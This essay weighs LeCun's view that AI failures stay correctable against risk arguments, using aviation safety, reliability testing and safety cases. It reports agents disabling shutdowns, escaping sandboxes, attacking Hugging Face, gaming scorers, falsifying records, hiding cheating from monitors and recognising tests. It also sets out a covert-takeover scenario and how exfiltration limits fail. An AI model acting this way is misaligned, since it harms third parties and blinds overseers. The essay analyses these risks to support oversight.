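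These numbers are invented, but people do disagree about whether corrections lower p faster than new abilities raise it. Anyone defending a value of p would have to explain what a system must be able to do to cause irrecoverable harm, then examine actual failures to see how close the systems came, how long nobody noticed, and what stopped them.

According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity. That is a good reason to put p very low for present systems, but not for much cleverer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares put p close to one for a superintelligence because they think nobody would get a second attempt.

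### Counting only the winners

In a public debate in Toronto in 2023, LeCun listed old alarms about technology that look foolish now, which might seem to support a low p. Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, and people once thought nobody could breathe on a fast train. LeCun's critics answer that he lists only technologies that turned out well. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by its survivors.

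Leaded petrol is another example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound soon died of lead poisoning, and doctors warned in 1925 that the exhaust would slowly poison everybody else. They were right, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that seemed ideal because they were neither flammable nor toxic, but that turned out to damage the ozone layer.

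LeCun's defenders can reply that people discovered the harm from leaded petrol and the damage to the ozone layer, and got rid of the causes. A fuller list of technologies makes the jet engine look less typical, but every failure on it was recoverable. LeCun also never promised that every technology would become safe. He says people won't build what they find to be unsafe, though they took about a century to give up leaded petrol.

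The fuller list is still poor evidence about p. It could not include a technology that had ended humanity, because nobody would be left to compile it. Trains and petrol could never have killed everybody, so surviving them is not evidence that we would survive a technology that could. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases perhaps could, and people have not relied on trial and error to manage those risks.

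LeCun's argument is stronger if he uses the jet engine only to illustrate how engineers work. How he chose the example then doesn't matter, but he needs a reason to expect the same method to work on AI. One obvious difference is that an AI system might interfere with the people trying to fix it, which an engine cannot do.

### Would AI let people correct it?

Unlike a cracked turbine disk, an AI agent might hide a fault from inspectors if being corrected would stop it from finishing its task. LeCun thinks a machine would seek power only if somebody had built in a drive to dominate. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Money, information, computing power and staying switched on would help a machine cure cancer or corner the market in tin. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher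 Nick Bostrom later named it.

Russell and LeCun argued about this on Facebook in 2019. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores one point for fetching the coffee and loses c points for the effort of disabling its off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, somebody will turn it off on the way with probability q, so its expected score is 1 − q. If it disables the switch, it scores 1 − c. It therefore disables the switch whenever c is less than q, even though it has no instinct for survival.

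LeCun answered that engineers would add safeguards to the goal. With a penalty of d points for touching the switch, the robot leaves it alone as long as c + d is more than q. This works because the engineers thought of the switch, but they may not have thought of the robot locking the kitchen door behind it. LeCun would add a penalty for that after it happened, so his answer depends on people being able to recover from the first unexpected failure.

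Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among k others. If its goal gives every outcome a random value, shutdown has a 1 in k + 1 chance of being the best. With 99 alternatives, staying on is best under 99 per cent of random goals.

The theorem covers agents that plan perfectly, in worlds with a certain kind of symmetry. Developers don't pick goals at random, and training doesn't produce perfect planners. Turner has warned against treating his result as a forecast about trained networks. The theorem shows that a machine could have reason to avoid shutdown without anybody building in a drive for power, but it doesn't predict how often a real model will avoid shutdown.

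In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some of OpenAI's models often disabled the shutdown, and occasionally did so even when instructed to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then made it clearer in the instructions that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models had no particular tendency to keep themselves running, although they had still bypassed a stop command to finish the maths problems.

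Another experiment that year, at OpenAI, is more worrying for anyone who relies on correction. Researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote, in its step-by-step reasoning, about how to cheat. The model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing about it. Aircraft mechanics don't face this problem, because inspecting an engine doesn't make its next crack harder to find.

Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025 and found none of them egregiously misaligned, though all of them behaved in concerning ways in simulated settings. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models manipulated people to get results. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These were all tests, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

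### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also in a test, but they attacked a real company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account. In the spring OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes, and many agents were not permitted to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal server, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet.

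An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with the next problem did not know how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI's security staff closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. On 8 July, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

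The agents were taking a test of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the harder they worked, the further some of them strayed from what anyone had asked them to do.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task in the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They thought it would reject answers obtained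 by cheating, but OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were taking control of one of its research clusters, and the company connected the two events the next day. The agents had obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data.

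Both sides of the dispute over drives can find support here. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn how the scorer behaved, which we would not expect from agents driven to survive. Others read the message board, called the plan unethical and refused to join.

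But agents also gathered passwords, access and information, and some dropped their own tasks to collect them for the group. Nobody had designed them to want these things. LeCun says the agents were doing what they had been asked to do, and instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour from a system doing what it is asked. He is probably right that the agents did not want power, but they still gained a good deal of it.

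Training may explain the behaviour better than any general law about goals. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. Bengio makes the same point in an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). When a scoring program fails to detect a cheat, it rewards it, and the model becomes more likely to cheat that way again. If developers penalise only the cheats they notice, they may end up with a model that is good at cheating in ways they don't notice.

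### What the companies did next

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. When a monitor raises the most severe kind of alarm, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

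In August OpenAI paused a major part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes Altman telling the journalist Alex Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down." OpenAI had earlier paused internal use of a model after models got round restrictions to finish their tasks. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz called that behaviour an early form of instrumental convergence and praised the company for stopping to build safeguards and for publishing the details.

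Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests that it had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to the Hindustan Times, one model read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Another was supposed to attack a fictional business but found a real one with a similar name and deleted some of its records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real computers installed. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent had reported unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency in December 2025, so the problem was neither new nor confined to American companies.

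In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then began publishing incident reports under a new framework, and Forlini (2026) covered the first batch in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that several federal sites were also involved.

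In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

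By mid-October OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents. One model kept looking for a way past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Another found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". On 6 October a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

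California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state counts the attack on Hugging Face among at least 80 cyber incidents, a claim no court has yet tested. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

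### Are the corrections keeping up?

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He thinks many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had just called the same weakness one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". The two agree that the weakness exists but disagree about whether the industry will fix it in time.

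Good evidence supports LeCun's view. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had not switched them on for the test that went wrong. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the safeguards it gives customers can make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. Readers of an investigator's blog post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply disconnected the machines from the internet, and by the autumn it had more or less done so.

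METR and Redwood did not check these claims, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring knowing how this attack had worked, so this attack is an easier test of the monitoring than the next one will be. Cutting off the agents' internet access is useful mainly in the laboratory. Customers buy agents to do things on the internet, so OpenAI will have to rely on its other safeguards once it sells them.

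The dates also support LeCun's view. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, before OpenAI made its changes, though the steady disclosures through the autumn gave the impression that things were getting worse. No failure on the scale of July's has come to light since August, and the known ones are milder. A grader tried to file false reports, and an agent wrote scripts that it never used.

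But OpenAI took until August or September to discover three of the four June incidents it disclosed in October. If discovery still takes that long, the autumn may look quiet only because nobody has found its incidents yet.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, thinks that failures are outpacing corrections. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) compares the attack with cheating that researchers documented six months earlier, when single agents edited the tests they were supposed to pass. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together for days and trying to alter the records of what they had done. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false accounts of the agents' commands, though the false accounts that investigators noticed were small, obvious trials.

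Cotra feels that this incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She gives no scale for measuring that, so it is an impression rather than a risk estimate. Her account of how things could go wrong is more useful. Agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit each new model as the company builds it. Meanwhile, the company would be handing over more of its work to those models. She expects agents to be capable of setting up such an operation within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

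This would make a failure irrecoverable even without a sudden leap in intelligence, because the people who should correct it would not know about it. Each of Cotra's later steps could fail, and somebody might notice the missing computing power. The July agents were not even trying to stay hidden for long, but OpenAI still took more than two months from the first note to raise an alarm that led to the whole story. Cotra worries that more careful agents would give no such clear warning.

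The newest model gives her side some support. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and OpenAI depends heavily on those monitors. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, so that problem seems at best partly fixed.

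### What to watch for

Counting incidents won't settle the argument. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above its earlier peak of 10.5 in March, but people were also using more agents and looking harder for trouble. Aviation measures accidents per flight. A useful figure for AI would be serious incidents per hour of agent work, with each incident dated by when it happened rather than when somebody announced it.

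If that rate fell for several years while agents took on harder work, LeCun would have a strong case. His case would be stronger still if developers caught failures within minutes and corrected faults stayed corrected in the next model. The evidence would favour Cotra if the same faults kept returning in new forms, or if victims and journalists kept finding them before developers did. An agent that disabled its monitors, or kept running elsewhere after its operators thought they had stopped it, would be worse than a larger attack that they stopped at once.

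A long period without reported failures would be the hardest result to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell whether failures had been corrected or concealed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Nuclear operators can learn from small faults only if somebody reports them.

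METR wants independent investigators to establish the cause of each serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions they would ask, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether agents deceived people, and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. A full investigation could take months, longer than OpenAI took to replace GPT-6.1 with GPT-6.2.

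Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI will give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding what they do. It may examine only the models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Even if Apollo finds no such signs, models may have sabotaged work or hidden their actions during periods it was not allowed to examine.

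## Does passing tests show how an AI system will behave in use?

Even if OpenAI let Apollo examine every model and every training period, Apollo would still have to infer from tests how a model will behave once customers use it. Aviation authorities make the same inference when they certify an engine. They assume that the engine they test is essentially the one airlines will fly, that engineers can list the conditions it will meet, and that it doesn't run differently when somebody is watching.

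### Is the system in use the one that developers tested?

AI starts with an advantage over aviation in testing, because copies of a trained model are identical and a developer that tests one copy has tested them all. Turbine disks vary slightly from one forging to the next, and the DC-10 crash at Sioux City was caused by a flaw in the metal of a single disk.

But customers usually combine the model with instructions, tools and other software, all of which change what it does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many organisations build on somebody else's model, which the owner may update without telling them. The system they run may then differ from the one they tested. Anybody can also alter an open-weight model directly.

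Even an unchanged model can give different results on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times with the models' deliberate randomness turned off wherever the developer allowed it, and the results still varied. One likely cause is that a server groups requests differently when it is busy, which can change how it rounds numbers. Because an agent takes many steps, a tiny difference early on can change what it does later.

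### What aviation authorities would approve

Aviation authorities have dealt with machine learning mainly by limiting which systems they will consider. EASA's first AI roadmap, published in 2020 and revised in 2023, sorts systems by how much they do without a person: level 1 systems assist somebody, level 2 systems share the work, and level 3 systems act largely on their own.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules on the trustworthiness of AI. They stop at level 2 and cover models that learn from a fixed collection of data. The manufacturer must finish training the model before approval, and the model may not keep learning in service. EASA postponed rules for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. AI laboratories use reinforcement learning to train their agents, so the proposed rules would not cover an agent like the ones that attacked Hugging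 Face, both because of how it was trained and because it is free to act alone.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA can assess a learned system once and treat each retrained version as a design change. A learning system would need continual checks in service, and the FAA hasn't settled how to do them. It wants to start with uses where a failure would do little harm.

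The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are jointly writing AS6983, which will set out the evidence that manufacturers should supply. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes what EASA already expects. Engineers normally work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, a path drawn as a V. EASA adds a second V for training and checking the model. The manufacturer must put a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do with unfamiliar data, and show that it behaves stably in all the conditions it is meant for, including rare combinations.

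Aviation software has five levels, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have so far fitted machine learning into the existing process only up to level C, for jobs such as reading runway signs. Level C covers software whose failure would be "major", the rating Boeing gave a false activation of MCAS. The usual methods of checking are not enough for machine learning at levels A and B.

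Christensen and colleagues also show how tightly engineers have to confine a neural network before they can guarantee its output. A new collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers have worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table, but the full table is hundreds of gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. A small neural network can replace most of the table. The researchers tested networks on every table entry in simplified versions of the system, and the best networks matched at least 97 per cent of the entries. They stored the exceptions in a small table that the computer checks first, so the combined system always gives the same advice as the original table.

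This works because the engineers can list every input and already know the right answer to each. But nobody can list everything a customer might ask an agent to do, and nobody has written down a right answer for much of it.

### How reliable are agents?

Rabanser's team at Princeton includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for calm partly because a capable model may not make a dependable product. The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

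An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time may fail at the same fifth of its tasks every time, or fail at any task one time in five. The first kind of agent is much easier to work with, because users can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score consistency separately from success. An agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for consistency on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and close to zero if it succeeds about half the time.

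Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. The agents mostly handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success more closely, but on the general tasks it had not become a much better guide to which answers were wrong.

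The engineers' side can point to one clear improvement, which is that the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service job much less often than earlier ones. Serious violations were rare, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and catastrophically the rest would look fine on average.

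These tests are too small to rule out rare disasters. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and by the 3/T rule for engine tests, a failure that never occurred in them could still happen as often as once in 43 runs. The true limit is looser, because five attempts at one task are not independent. Rabanser's team also used a single agent program for each set of tasks, relied on an LLM to judge violations, and did not test deliberate attacks. The 15 models tested included none of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The study gives good reason to doubt that agents automatically become more dependable as they become more capable, but its scores don't measure failure rates in a real job.

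### A certificate with a number on it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want AI regulators to set numerical limits, as aviation regulators do. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show by sampling that its system stays within the limit. Levy and Perl insist on this order because no engineer can calculate how much risk the public should accept. They found no major AI law or framework that sets such a limit.

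Their example is a car that brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian. The developer takes a picture that the system classifies correctly, adds random glare, scratches or noise within the agreed range many times, and records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If the results follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall, even if that never happened in the sample. The developer repeats this with many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

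Assuming a bell curve lets the method work with a sample of a few thousand, but this assumption is also its weakest part. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, far beyond anything in a sample that size, so the sample can't show whether the curve keeps its shape that far out. With language models, the results often don't follow a bell curve. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text, the formal guarantee failed, although the estimates were still close. One estimate was 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61. That error is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

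The margin of error also requires many test pictures. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To keep the margin below δ with 99 per cent confidence, the developer needs ln(100)/(2δ²) pictures. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below δ would take about ln(100)/δ trials if none failed, which is far fewer when δ is small.

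| Highest acceptable failure rate | Pictures needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

Testing the number of pictures that Hoeffding's inequality requires in the bottom row would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl use aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for the braking system, which they call a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. A certificate for a failure rate of one in 1,000 pictures is practical, and for many uses it would be better than the paperwork regulators accept now.

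Whatever the limit, the certificate covers only the agreed inputs. If the authority didn't list snow, the certificate gives no assurance in a snowstorm. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

### Why millions of cheap trials may not help

An AI developer can run more trials overnight than an engine maker runs in years. This is a real advantage for finding common faults, but the trials have to resemble use. Suppose a fraction u of real situations are of a kind that the tests leave out. Then:

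failure rate in use = (1 − u) × rate in tested situations + u × rate in untested situations

A million trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate in the kinds of situation tested is below about three in a million. But suppose 1 per cent of situations in real use are of a kind that was not tested, and the system fails in one in 100 of those. It will then fail about once in 10,000 uses, over 30 times that limit. Even a billion more trials in the kinds of situation already tested would not detect these failures.

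Apparently trivial differences between tests and use can change how a model behaves. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading LLMs switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after small changes in formatting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (*Safety Cases*, 2024) add that users may put far more effort into getting round a model's restrictions than its testers did. They also worry about inputs too rare to come up in tests but common enough to come up in use. If one request in ten million sets off a dangerous response, a million random tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while a billion customer requests would include about a hundred.

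Developers can make their tests more realistic by replaying customers' past requests or releasing a model to a few people first. Replaying requests works better for chatbots than for agents, because the websites and people an agent deals with react to what it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defends training the most capable models without live internet access, a safety precaution that is sensible after July but makes training less like the work customers will want the agents to do.

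### Models that can tell they are in a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have given the same misleading result, but researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

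An LLM can detect tests without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about them. In 2025 researchers led by Joe Needham gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. People scored 92 per cent. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work.

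Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in September 2025, using 26 tests with more than 180 settings to look for covert actions, such as lying about results or deliberately doing badly. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason from written principles against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions then fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

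The researchers could not rule out that some of this improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The trained models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it treated the situation as real.

Later models have made test results harder to interpret. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's report on how it tested the model), Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model in some cases behaved worse. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo declined to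 give a formal assessment. Apollo had found no blatant misbehaviour, but did not think its tests could provide much evidence either way.

Counting such remarks gives only a rough measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A model that always suspected it was being tested might behave well in use too, at least until something convinced it that nobody was checking.

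Developers could measure how AI systems behave in use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars on the road. OpenAI says it now monitors its most advanced models in most of the settings where people use them. Monitoring finds failures after they happen, so it suits failures that people can recover from.

### Would a perfectly reliable model be safe?

Even if a developer overcame all this and knew exactly how its model would behave, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson would say that it had measured the wrong thing, because safety depends on the whole system in which a component works. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), of Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's criticism to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by Bengio. The report defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and Dobbe thinks this definition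 mistakes a model's reliability for safety.

He argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face-recognition system may work perfectly for a government that uses it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast may be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. The 737 MAX also supports his argument. Levy and Perl repeat the claim that no airliner has ever crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard. If that is still true after two MAX crashes, it is only because MCAS did what its specification required.

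Dobbe also uses Leveson's idea of the "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that metal places on what an engineer can build, so people keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do. He thinks general-purpose AI is the extreme case and calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". For dangerous jobs, he would usually prefer a simpler system built for the purpose.

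McDermid, Jia and Habli, who are also safety engineers, agree in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that most harms depend on context. In a care home, a humanoid robot needs to limit its force around frail people, while in a factory the priority for the same robot may be that staff can disable it before repairing it. But they also see a role for AI laboratories' work on the model itself. They compare a model's ability to escape control, or to help somebody make a weapon, to an engine that bursts and cuts the pipes and cables around it. Aircraft engineers study that danger separately because it can affect so many other parts. McDermid and colleagues also suggest that AI developers borrow the idea of common failures by checking whether several guardrails share one weakness.

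Dobbe overstates the point when he writes that nobody can make any claim about safety without a context. If a model is too weak to help anybody make a biological weapon, that is a useful fact about safety wherever people use it. His weather forecast example is also an easy case, because a forecast cannot act to bypass the pilot. An AI agent may try to bypass its safeguards, so people who rely on safeguards outside the model also need to know something about the model itself.

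The July attack supports both sides. It happened in a laboratory, before there was any customer or use to analyse, so developers have to study models in isolation. But it succeeded largely because of weaknesses in the sandbox, the monitoring and the management, which Leveson would have examined.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings together evidence about the model and its surroundings. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it applies only to a given context and has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system, the evidence is test results and other facts, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence is not enough without the argument, though it is tempting to skip it. If a model fails to design a weapon in a test, someone still has to explain why it would also fail with better tools and an expert's help.

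Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

- the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
- it could cause one, but controls such as monitoring prevent it
- it could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended
- trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. Arguments from good behaviour can fail if a model meets unfamiliar situations, or if it behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. They think ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances.

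In a simple example of an argument from control, a company wants coding agents to work inside its network for 180 days. It must prevent any agent from sending a copy of the model's parameters to an outside computer, where the company could not switch the copy off. The parameter file is 1,000 gigabytes.

- Claim: no agent will send out a full copy within 180 days.
- Argument: each agent can send at most one gigabyte a day, or 180 gigabytes in all, which is much less than the file.
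- Evidence: tests of the limit, a report from a team that tried to get round it, and a study showing that nobody can compress the file to anywhere near 180 gigabytes.

The case is attractive because it does not depend on how the agents behave when they think nobody is watching. But the last step in Clymer and colleagues' method is to check what could go wrong when parts of the system interact, and the case fails this step because ten agents working together could send out 1,800 gigabytes. The company could fix this by limiting the whole network to one gigabyte a day. The argument would then depend on there being no other way out, and OpenAI's repairs in July failed to ensure that.

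In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

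According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the documents would cover the model's training, the sandboxes and the monitoring, and staff would track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Another team member would write a dissenting report on weaknesses in the case. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review it, and any one of them could stop the run. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to advance to each new stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the September plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

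The main criticism of safety cases for AI is that the method suits systems that change little. As Lee and colleagues explain, it came from industries where engineers know a system's boundaries, its design and the ways it can fail, and where the argument mostly holds until the next design change. AI developers, however, discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Training runs are especially awkward because training changes the model that the argument is about.

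Leveson objected earlier that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. An official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

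OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible answer to this. Clymer and colleagues propose something similar, a "risk case" in which someone argues against the system as a prosecutor would. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, just as the people who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing. Even a determined dissenter would have only weaker models as evidence of what the next one might do, unless somebody understood the design well enough to predict its behavior.

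## Can a design be both safe and more capable than people?

LeCun thinks developers can't make LLMs safe by training them to behave, so he wants to build a different kind of system that would be "controllable and safe by design", as he said in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The proposal is appealing because a machine's behavior is easier to predict if its safety rules are in one known place.

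A machine that is both safe and more capable than people can protect anyone only if three conditions hold. First, it must be possible to build such a machine. Second, engineers must work out how to build it before somebody builds a dangerous alternative. Third, developers must choose the safe design, even if a less safe one is cheaper or does more. People often argue only about the first condition.

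### What chess programs show

In a narrow sense, safe superhuman machines have existed for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The free chess program Stockfish would now beat any human player, and nobody considers it an existential threat.

The chess engine Stockfish is safe for reasons that have little to do with how well it plays. It deals only with a board of 64 squares, and the rules of chess determine exactly what follows from each move. Its programmers could define winning completely. It can output only moves, so it could not disable an off switch even if doing so would help it win.

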